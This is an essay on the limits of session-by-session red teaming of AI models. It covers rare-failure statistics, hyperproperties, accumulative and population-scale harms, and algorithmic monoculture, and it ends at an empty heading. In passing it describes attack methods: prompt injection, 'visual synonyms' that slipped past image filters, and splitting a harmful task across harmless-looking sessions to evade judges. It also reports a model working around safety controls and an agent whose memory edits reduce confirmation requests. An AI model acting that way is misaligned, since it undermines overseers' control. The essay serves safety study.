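# Hazards that conversation-level red teaming cannot reveal, and the methods that can

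## What conversation-level red teaming tests

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately probing it for harmful or unwanted behavior. Usually a tester, either a person or another AI model, exchanges messages with a model, tries to draw out behavior its developer does not want, and keeps the transcript for someone to judge. Red teaming is conversation-level when one tester talks to one model and the judgment is based on the transcript. A session is one continuous exchange of this kind, whether it contains one question or fifty.

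Red-teaming sessions turn up many real faults, and AI companies rely on them heavily before releasing a model. But sessions miss some hazards because they don't occur within a single conversation. These hazards build up over months of use, across a whole population, among several AI agents (programs that take actions for a user as well as answering questions), or through slow changes in skills and institutions.

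### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming comes from the military. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US armed forces assigned some of their own people to play the enemy in war games and look for weaknesses in the defense. The team was called red because the presumed enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. The paper also mentions a much older role, the Devil's Advocate, which the Catholic Church established in the thirteenth century to question nominees for sainthood. Computer security later adopted the term "red team". A security red team attacks its client's own network, and its success is easy to measure by whether it gets in.

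AI developers adopted the name without that measure. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and industry. Participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but acknowledged that no best practices for it existed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the practice's military origins also led testers to see harm as something hostile actors impose, which draws attention away from the everyday vulnerabilities of ordinary users. A tester with this view is more likely to think of someone trying to build a bomb than of a lonely pensioner.

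Early exercises were simple. In one, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises from the same period and found that some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, which could leave risks that took more work untested.

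### How a session runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that one developer follows. OpenAI first decides which risks to test and recruits outside experts with relevant expertise. It gave priority to natural science and cybersecurity, among other fields, for the language model GPT-4, and to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. It then chooses a version of the model, with or without safeguards, and gives the testers written instructions on what the product does, which risks to concentrate on and how to record results. The testers write prompts, read the answers and try again. For each finding, they typically submit the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of risk and a severity rating.

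OpenAI's staff judge the example afterwards. They ask whether an existing policy covers it and, if so, whether the answer violates that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change the behavior they want from the model.

Developers then fix the faults that testers find. Testers of DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defenses against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses before release. Testers' prompts can also be used to build automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the testers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote each offending request. Engineers can repeat such a test on every later version with little effort.

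The largest public exercise of the early period took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacking conference, where visitors attacked eight language models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, reports that more than 2,200 people took part, in 50-minute slots. The organizers had set 21 challenges in advance, including making a model reveal a hidden credit card number and making it claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's license. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, over a thousand of them successful. Across all the challenges, judges accepted about half of the submissions as real vulnerabilities. Some participants objected that working from a fixed list of targets was hardly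 red teaming, because nobody could discover a problem that the organizers had not already thought of.

That objection has some experimental support. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words, some of which didn't specify what would count as harmful. The paper then reports an experiment that kept the attacking model and its method the same and varied only the instructions, over 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the target risk either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. The paper concludes that "risk coverage is a design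 decision rather than a discovery." The experiment measured how often attacks worked, not which kinds of harm an exercise can reach, but testers who aren't asked about dependence or lost skills will seldom report on either.

### How practice has changed since 2024

The biggest change is automation. In July 2026 OpenAI described an attacking model that works much as a human tester does, sending a prompt, observing the reply and adjusting. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this model found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios in one test, compared with 13% for human testers. The attacks were prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI also uses the attacks directly in training to fix the faults they reveal. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on only 0.05% of the attacking model's direct injections.

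Red teaming now also targets AI agents, which act for users. OpenAI has worked with CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, to red-team such products, including ChatGPT Agent. Agents use tools and keep a memory over many steps, so a single reply reveals little about how they behave. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) therefore calls for judging an agent's whole sequence of actions. It also lists the reliability of automated judges as one of the field's major unsolved problems.

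Developers now run other tests alongside red teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers harmful requests made in one message and over several, conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and an automated audit of the model's behavior. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Such a failure can appear in a transcript, and a tester might find it with enough sessions.

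Research practice may be slower to change. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked on single prompts and single replies, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming language models. Most were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so these figures are weak evidence about the large companies. One interviewee said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, which suggests that some of the interviews date from around 2024.

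### What practitioners say it can and cannot do

Red teaming works best on specific faults that others can reproduce. Friedler and colleagues give the leaked card number as an ideal example, because everyone can agree that the system failed. The engineer can rerun the prompt that caused the failure to check whether the repair worked. Few other ways of studying AI lead so directly from finding a fault to fixing it, and the fall in successful attacks on OpenAI's recent models shows how much this process can achieve when a company devotes enough computing power to it.

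The Data & Society brief also says that red teaming works badly when the outcome is complex or contested. Testers assessing "fairness" without an agreed definition will end up arguing about whether they found anything. The brief warns against using red teaming as a seal of approval, since testers learn only about the tests they ran. CSET similarly notes that an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but never that there are none. Neither organization wants to abandon the practice. Data & Society's later study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin, et al., 2025), still calls it an "early and promising approach."

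In OpenAI's list of red teaming's limits, Ahmad and colleagues write that the method alone is "not a panacea for risk assessment." Their main reasons are practical. A company may change a model after the testers have finished with it. The work takes a lot of time and money, and it can distress the people who do it. As models grow more capable, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. A footnote adds that some of OpenAI's policies do not correspond to anything visible in a single exchange, and that the company may enforce them by monitoring use and acting against accounts. Ahmad and colleagues thus acknowledge that some misconduct becomes visible only across more than one exchange, but they have rule-breaking users in mind and do not discuss harm that nobody intends.

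### What testers hold constant

Every test simplifies, and a normal session simplifies in four ways.

A red-teaming conversation has only one user, and the tester is an unusual user because they are playing a part, have no history with the model and will not act on its advice.

Conversation-level red teaming tests a single model. CSET notes that most exercises examine a model apart from the systems around it and the later consequences of its outputs. In its example, a hacker gets help from a chatbot, but the resulting damage depends partly on the network under attack, so testers cannot determine it by questioning the chatbot.

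Red-teaming exercises are short. In the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, they lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and automated attackers were often limited to a fixed number of queries. Even two weeks of trying to make a model fail is a different experience from relying on it through a divorce or a school year.

Finally, the judge sees a record of what the model produced, usually text. The verdict, whether a yes or no or a score from another language model, cannot cover what a reader went on to do. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb instructions with fictional instructions that would never work, leaving the judge to decide whether willingness to answer is already a failure. Anthropic had a related difficulty when it tested whether its model could run an influence campaign. A variant without safeguards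 scored within the range the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, in part because the targets were simulated, which leaves open whether the campaign would persuade real people.

Newer methods loosen some of these constraints. Multi-turn conversations give the tester more room, and tests of agents let the judge look at actions. When OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an agent running a real vending machine, an attack succeeded if the agent changed a price or canceled an order. But even when an automated attacker runs a million sessions, each is judged separately, and each is a brief exchange that isn't part of a real person's life.

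### Four families of hazard

Conversation-level red teaming misses four kinds of hazard. The examples here are invented, and none depends on a malicious user or a faulty answer.

Accumulative harm develops in one person through repeated use. For example, a widower might talk to a chatbot every evening and, after eight months, have stopped calling his friends, even though the chatbot's replies were kind and sensible each time.

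Population-scale harm appears only in the pattern across many people. For example, thirty thousand job applicants ask the same assistant to improve their cover letters. Every letter gets better, but the letters are so similar that employers can no longer tell the applicants apart.

A multi-agent hazard arises when AI agents interact, so testing each agent alone does not reveal it. Suppose two online shops let agents set the price of the same secondhand book. One agent is told to match the other shop's price, and the other is told to charge two percent more than its rival. Both follow their instructions, but the price rises two percent with each round of updates, and by morning the book is extremely expensive.

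Slow societal effects are changes in skills, jobs, knowledge or institutions that take months or years to appear. For example, a law firm might have an AI assistant draft its contracts. Even if the drafts are good, junior lawyers would no longer learn by drafting, and ten years later few people at the firm could spot a bad clause.

### Outputs and what follows from them

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) distinguishes the first-order effects of an AI system, which are its immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term results that may follow once people use it. Evaluators can judge first-order matters, such as whether an answer is accurate or contains a slur, by examining the answer. They can't tell from answers alone whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work, which is a second-order question, because that depends on how people use what they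 read. The paper sometimes puts broader changes in society in a third order, but usually counts them as second-order effects.

They are more hopeful about red teaming than Data & Society is. They think it can reveal who a harm affects and how it spreads, and that it is especially valuable in fields such as education and health care, where harms may emerge gradually. However, they mean a broad version of red teaming, in which members of the public test the system over repeated rounds, alongside field tests that observe people over days or weeks. Their requirements for a red-teaming challenge also include a policy or set of rules for identifying violations, and a judge who applies such rules to one transcript is still answering a first-order question.

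The two ways of sorting do not match perfectly. The widower's isolation and the law firm's lost skills are clearly second-order effects. But the sameness of the cover letters is a property of the outputs, and anyone could see it by comparing a few hundred letters. The runaway book price also consists of outputs, and it takes one night. Testers can therefore miss even a fast, direct hazard in a session if the evidence for it lies in more than one transcript.

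## Why single sessions cannot reveal some hazards

The verdict in a session test, "pass" or "fail", depends only on the transcript of one conversation. An exercise with 10,000 sessions applies the same test to each transcript separately and counts the failures.

Conversation-level red teaming works when the hazard is a property of a single conversation, such as a leaked credit card number. But whether the widower loses touch with his friends depends on his whole sequence of sessions and on what he does between them. Whether employers can still tell applicants apart depends on how the cover letters vary from one applicant to the next. The runaway book price depends on the state of two agents at once.

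Testers can miss a hazard for two reasons. One is a sampling limit, where the failure would be visible in a transcript but is too rare to appear in the sessions tested, so running more sessions would help. The other is a structural limit, where the hazard is not a property of any single transcript and judging more sessions one by one would not reveal it.

### Failures too rare to turn up

Suppose testers run 10,000 sessions and find no failures. If the model's failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that. At that rate, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day.

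Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the upper limit is always close to three divided by the number of clean trials. If automated testing produced a million clean sessions, the limit would fall to 300 failures a day. Rare faults still matter after release. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* points out that coding agents now write so much production code that even a low failure rate per session produces many incidents.

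Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the same arithmetic into a general measure. A test's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. A run with no failures favors the lower rate, but the evidence is weaker when the worrying rate is lower. If the worrying rate is 1%, 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds that the model is the worse one. If it is one in 100,000, halving the odds takes 138,629 prompts. A developer who can run only 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds when the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur advises such developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark.

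Kaur is defending testing as much as criticizing it. A clean run is strong evidence when failures are fairly common. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The evidence is weaker for rarer failures, since a model that fails once in 10,000 sessions still has a 36.8% chance of passing 10,000 of them. At 100 million sessions a day, that model would fail 10,000 times daily.

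The number of sessions can also overstate the evidence. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation between the answers, 10,000 prompts count as roughly 2,900 independent ones under Kaur's approximate correction. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 0.1%, or 100,000 failures a day. Similarly, when an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial.

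That one trial can still be very informative. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence when the worrying failure rate is one in a thousand. The campaign is informative because its success rate differs so much between the two kinds of model, and an attack that succeeded 90% of the time against both would not help the tester tell them apart.

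These figures rest on assumed failure rates, as Kaur acknowledges, and the mathematics dates from 1983. They also apply only to conversations like the ones tested. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found little resemblance, so finding no failures on those benchmarks doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use without a further assumption. Readers of company reports often can't do the calculation. In nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator.

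All of this counts only sessions that the judge would fail. A judge who reads one transcript at a time would pass each of the widower's roughly 240 sessions over eight months, and could pass any number of further sessions without learning whether he still sees his friends.

### Properties of one run and properties of many

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to prove that programs were secure. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a program. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies it if all the program's traces belong to the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because an inspector can check each run separately.

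Some requirements can't be checked one run at a time. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a service that must respond in less than one second on average across all its runs. One slow run doesn't show whether the service violates the requirement, because the average also depends on the other runs. They therefore defined a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces (runs), so checking one means accepting or rejecting the program's whole collection of runs.

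Another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples resembles a red teamer's situation. A system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who collects all of them can reconstruct it. Each run may output one share, which is harmless alone, but the runs together violate the requirement if they reveal every share. An inspector can always prove a violation by producing k traces, and Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this type k-safety. They also prove that an inspector can convert any such requirement into an ordinary trace property by running k copies of the system side by side and treating the combined record as one run.

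This result matters for AI testing because it shows that a hazard can still be testable despite a structural limit. Often the problem is that the judge reads too little at a time. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) applies the idea to AI systems and shows that a harmful task can be spread over sessions that each look harmless, so the violation is visible only when someone reads the sessions together.

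However, no fixed bundle size is enough if the number of shares has no fixed maximum. A finite set of slow runs also can't prove that a service's average response time is too high, because enough fast runs could still bring it down, so requirements about averages call for statistical evidence.

A program's trace can include everything relevant to the requirement, but a chat transcript leaves out most of a user's life. A judge can see that the cover letters are alike by reading them together, but could read all 240 of the widower's conversations and still not know whether he had stopped calling his friends, because none of them includes that information.

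Structural limits also vary in degree. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) shows that the statistical difference between transcripts from harmful and harmless cases limits how accurate any judge of a single transcript can be. If the transcripts don't differ at all, the judge can only guess. But the widower might mention one evening that he hasn't spoken to anyone in weeks, which would give an attentive judge some evidence.

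### Ten employers

A harm can be large across a population even when no individual decision reveals it. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.4^10, or about 0.01%. If they all use the same screening model and make identical decisions, the chance is 40%. Among 100,000 applicants, about ten would be rejected by every employer in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

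An auditor who examined any one employer would find a 40% rejection rate either way, and the average applicant would receive four rejections in both cases. Each rejection might also be defensible. The two cases differ only in how the rejections are distributed among applicants.

The auditor can detect the problem with linked records from any two of the ten employers. If the two decide independently, both will reject 16% of applicants, and if they decide identically, both will reject 40%. Results for a hundred people who applied to both firms would be enough to distinguish these cases. An auditor would do better to ask for linked records than for a larger sample, because even ten million decisions would not be enough without a way to match the applicants.

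Neither extreme is realistic. Employers look for similar qualities, so their decisions would overlap even without software. But two firms that buy the same model may set different thresholds. Finding where a job market falls between 0.01% and 40% requires real hiring records.

### Two hundred sessions

Accumulative harm has similar arithmetic. Suppose each session with a chatbot moves a person's trust in doctors by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody could reliably measure a change that small in one person after one conversation. The total change over many sessions depends on how much of the accumulated change the person keeps from one session to the next.

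If 90% of the person's total shift carries over between sessions, the other 10% fades. The total stops growing at 2 points, where that 10% equals the 0.2 points each new session adds. If everything carries over, the total keeps growing, and after 200 sessions the person has moved 40 points.

| Share carried over between sessions | After 1 session | After 10 sessions | After 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
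| 90% | 0.2 points | 1.3 points | 2 points |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 1.9 points | 17 points |
| 100% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | 40 points |

The three cases are identical after one session, and a small study could easily fail to tell them apart after ten. After 200 sessions, one person has barely changed and another may have stopped going to the doctor. The share of a session's effect that carries over to the next depends on the person, including what else they read and whom they talk to, and it does not appear in any transcript from the first session. Later transcripts may show traces of the change if the person starts to write differently.

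Real people are less regular than this. They may get used to a chatbot's flattery or grow tired of it, so each session would affect them less than the one before. They may also become more receptive as they come to trust the chatbot. Researchers can find out which happens only by following people over time, as they have begun to do in the trials lasting several weeks.

### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

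In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that AI safety work systematically underestimates harms like these, which depend on a history of use, because people concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They warn in particular against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use just because testers found no unacceptable response among the outputs they sampled. Longer test conversations don't justify that conclusion either if the judge labels only the final answer.

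Li and colleagues' main example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same account of events and learn which explanations the person accepts. Li and colleagues stress that this pattern is more than a sum of small failures. Repetition can make a claim more credible, details shared for separate tasks can reveal more when combined, and the same replies might do no damage in a different order.

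They give three reasons why such harms attract little notice. One is that the harms are less salient and harder to observe. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but a person who gradually loses confidence in their own judgment has nothing comparable to show.

Single sessions also make it hard to tell whether an assistant caused a harm. If a user becomes more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have driven the user to the assistant, or both. Telling these apart requires comparing the user with people who used the assistant differently or not at all. Red teaming seldom includes such a comparison, even for deliberate misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that reports rarely measure what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

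The remaining reason is that effects on people are harder to measure than a model's outputs. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score, but researchers studying people must choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and decide how much change matters. An average can hide serious harm to one group, yet a researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find a spurious effect.

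Li and colleagues argue that low visibility is a poor reason to take accumulative risks less seriously than existential ones, but they do not claim that accumulative risks are as severe. They use social media to suggest mechanisms to investigate, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects. They also note that a good assistant is supposed to change people, for example by making them more confident or less lonely, and that studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness. The paper is an argument and presents no new data on users. It also does not measure how much attention safety researchers pay to each type of risk, so the neglect it describes is plausible but unproven.

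Their most useful requirement is that anyone who alleges an accumulative harm must specify the adverse outcome and examine its relationship to AI use. A clean transcript cannot refute a harm that no transcript could reveal, so without this requirement a critic could allege any harm they feared. When the outcome is specified, researchers can look for it and may not find it.

### Widening the test

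Red teamers can hold longer conversations, turn on a model's memory, simulate months of use or examine the whole system around a model. Researchers have tried or proposed all of these methods, and each can reveal some of the hazards that brief sessions miss.

Longer conversations reveal failures that build up within a session. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared harmful requests made in one message with the same aims pursued over several turns. All three models tested behaved much worse over several turns, including models that had appeared robust when given the request in one message. Single-message testing therefore has a serious gap, but the evidence of these failures is still in one transcript, where an ordinary judge can find it.

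Testing an agent with persistent memory can reveal more, because its stored notes can change from one session to the next. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday 24-turn conversations with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps memory files and uses tools. Although the conversations contained no attack, the agent sometimes turned a passing preference into a permanent rule, which could lead it to ask for confirmation less often or use more powerful tools by default. The researchers scored the changes to the stored files for risk. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, routine chats scored 5.47 on average, about the same as versions containing a planted malicious instruction, which scored between 5.03 and 5.96.

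Xu and colleagues could detect this harm because it accumulated in a file. After each conversation, they read what had changed in the agent's memory, whereas a conventional judge would have read only the replies. Testers can use this approach for any hazard that develops in the AI system, but not for hazards that develop in the user.

Simulated users seem to avoid that problem. A language model plays the person, and testers can run as many sessions as they like. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, simulates up to three months of use, with an average of 1,991 sessions for each invented person. A tester could simulate the widower's eight months in much the same way.

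Simulated people do not behave enough like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, showed little real frustration, and gave the agent better reviews than people did. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

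Testers can't correct for simulated users' errors by subtracting a constant, because the errors run in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States and found that simulations underestimated how often agents succeeded on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These tasks were short, practical errands that gave the simulator a clear goal, and grief and dependence are likely to be harder to imitate.

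Dependence shows in whether someone chooses to come back, but a simulated user comes back because the program starts another session. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which checks simulators against real purchases, notes a similar limit in a widely used test, where the simulated customer cannot decline the goal it receives. Its willingness is "a fixed input, not a behavior." The paper also points out that the human role-players in earlier comparisons were not spending their own money either.

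In the toy calculation about attitudes, researchers want to know how much of each small change a person keeps, but a simulator's designer must either set that number or accept whatever the language model produces. If the simulated widower then writes that he feels abandoned, testers have learned only how a model continues a story about a lonely man. Li and colleagues therefore accept synthetic users for exploring how an assistant behaves, such as whether it grows more certain about an unresolved quarrel, but insist that simulated distress, trust or dependence does not establish those outcomes in people. A simulator calibrated on long-term human studies might do better, but the evidence would then come from those studies.

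In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) distinguish micro-level red teaming, which probes a model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system from conception to retirement. They divide the system's life into seven stages and give red teamers questions for each. At the start, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it asks how users might come to rely too much on the system, and during maintenance it checks whether anyone is monitoring for gradual declines in performance or growing bias. The proposal also covers interactions among agents and long-term effects on behavior and work.

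A team that did all this could find many of the hazards that session tests miss, but it would do so by tracking outcomes after release and studying people and groups of agents. Pass-or-fail verdicts on transcripts would be a small part of its work. System-level red teaming is therefore a good response to the claim that red teaming must be narrow, but it does not address the more specific criticism of judging sessions one by one. Majumdar and colleagues present a framework but do not report a trial of it. They acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI, and that the tools for tracing risks across interacting components do not yet exist.

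Wider testing also costs more and takes longer, and developers may reasonably object that it would delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the evidence required should match the product's role. They would require much less evidence for a tool that performs one isolated task than for an assistant that remembers users and gives them personal advice every day. They would also let developers test reversible safeguards while the longer studies continue.

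## How acceptable outputs can add up to a population-scale harm

Outputs that each pass review can do harm together in at least four ways. Tiny effects on many people can add up. The same advice, or the same mistake, can reach everyone at once. Outputs that benefit each user can reduce something users share, such as variety. Outputs can also change the norms and training data that shape later outputs.

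### Small effects on many people

Suppose 50 million people use an assistant, their loneliness scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and doctors consider a score above 70 severe. About 2.3% of users, or 1.14 million people, score above 70. If the assistant raises everyone's score by one point, that share grows to about 2.9%, and nearly 300,000 more people are severely lonely. Few people would notice a one-point change in themselves, and a randomized trial would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

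Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, points out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In his figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and 51% of the babies with the condition. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times the risk but accounted for only 13% of cases. Similarly, a developer who studied only its most vulnerable users could miss most of the people its product harms.

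In the 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong even if its effect on each victim is too small to notice, though some people doubt that such an effect is a harm at all. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) restates one of his cases. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that gives the same thousand victims an electric shock too weak to feel. Together the shocks cause eight hours of agony. Parfit held that each torturer acts as wrongly as someone who tortures one victim alone. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raised the same issue about people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak had harmed only slightly and painlessly.

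Parfit gave two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. The first was that each torturer adds imperceptibly to the pain of a thousand people, and these small additions sum to a large amount of pain. The second, for readers who think unfelt pain is impossible, was that the torturers act wrongly because of what they cause together. He later dropped this appeal to the group. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, judges each act by its expected effects, weighting each possible good or bad effect by its probability. This approach suits an AI company well, because a company that releases one model to 50 million people produces all of the expected effects through a single decision. A user, or a firm that buys the model, is more like one torturer among a thousand.

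McMahan objects that how badly off the victims are matters as well as the total pain, whatever caused the rest of their suffering. Suppose each torturer had a different thousand victims, so that a million people each felt one barely perceptible shock. The total pain would be the same, but nobody would be in agony, and McMahan considers this less seriously wrong. In the loneliness example, a point added to a contented person's score would matter little on his view, while a point added to the score of someone already at 69 would contribute to a serious harm. The comparison is limited, though, because the torturers know what they are doing and a developer may not.

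### The same advice everywhere

Identical advice can cause trouble even when it is correct. Suppose a road closes and 3,000 drivers an hour look for a detour. Two side roads can each carry 2,000 cars an hour, and drivers who choose for themselves split about evenly between them. Suppose instead that they all ask one assistant, and it recommends the road that is a minute shorter. That answer would be right for a driver traveling alone, but here it sends 3,000 cars an hour to a road that can carry 2,000.

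Shared mistakes are a more familiar worry. Suppose 1,000 accountants each have a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. If they err independently, about ten will misread it, and almost certainly no more than thirty. If they all rely on one assistant that has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 99% chance that none of them will get it wrong and a 1% chance that all of them will. As with the ten employers, the average is the same in both cases, but a tax office can handle ten mistakes more easily than a thousand.

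In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that sharing an accurate algorithm can cause harm even when nothing unexpected happens. Discussions of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, often compare it to a field of identical crops that one disease could destroy, which suggests that the danger comes only from unexpected events.

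### Better for each firm, worse for both

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate's true value is the same for both firms, and neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. All the rankings contain random errors, but the algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators. The evaluators err independently of each other, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available, who always accepts. Social welfare is the total value of the people hired.

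The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is still better, on average, than that ranking's second choice. The firm that hires second then does better with a fresh ranking than with its rival's.
- The firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

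Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what its rival did. Yet both firms would do better on average if both kept their human evaluators.

In a small example of how this can happen, firms choose among three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary, and care only about hiring the outstanding one. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the two types that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyze, in which each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for an evaluator and 0.45 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the outstanding candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 60.5%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring that candidate.

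| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each ends up with a 43.9% chance, slightly worse than the 44.2% they started with. When they share the algorithm, both miss the outstanding candidate whenever it ranks that person last, which happens 12.3% of the time. With two evaluators, both miss that person only 11.6% of the time, because the second may notice someone the first overlooked.

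Economists call such a side effect an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. A firm that adopts the algorithm gains from its accuracy, but its rival loses some of the benefit of an independent opinion.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result by gradually raising the algorithm's accuracy. When the algorithm is only as good as an evaluator, a firm whose rival uses it prefers an independent evaluator. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. Somewhere in between, the firm does equally well against that rival with either one. By the condition about weaker competitors, a firm using an evaluator would do better still if its rival also used one, so both firms would do better with evaluators than with the shared algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, but that increase is enough to make each firm adopt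 it.

The theorem shows only that a loss is possible, not that it is large or common. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from sharing it. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett-Luce, sharing has no effect in itself. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples of a loss, with two firms and three candidates, welfare was about 4% lower. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551.

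Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set a limit on the damage. In their version of the model, which allows any number of firms and sources of advice, firms that each choose what is best for themselves still achieve at least half the welfare of the best combination of choices. They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad", although half is a large worst-case loss. The guarantee also assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source is at least as likely to rank two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If bias can make the wrong order twice as likely as the right one, the guaranteed share falls from a half to a fifth.

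### How a shared writing assistant changes style

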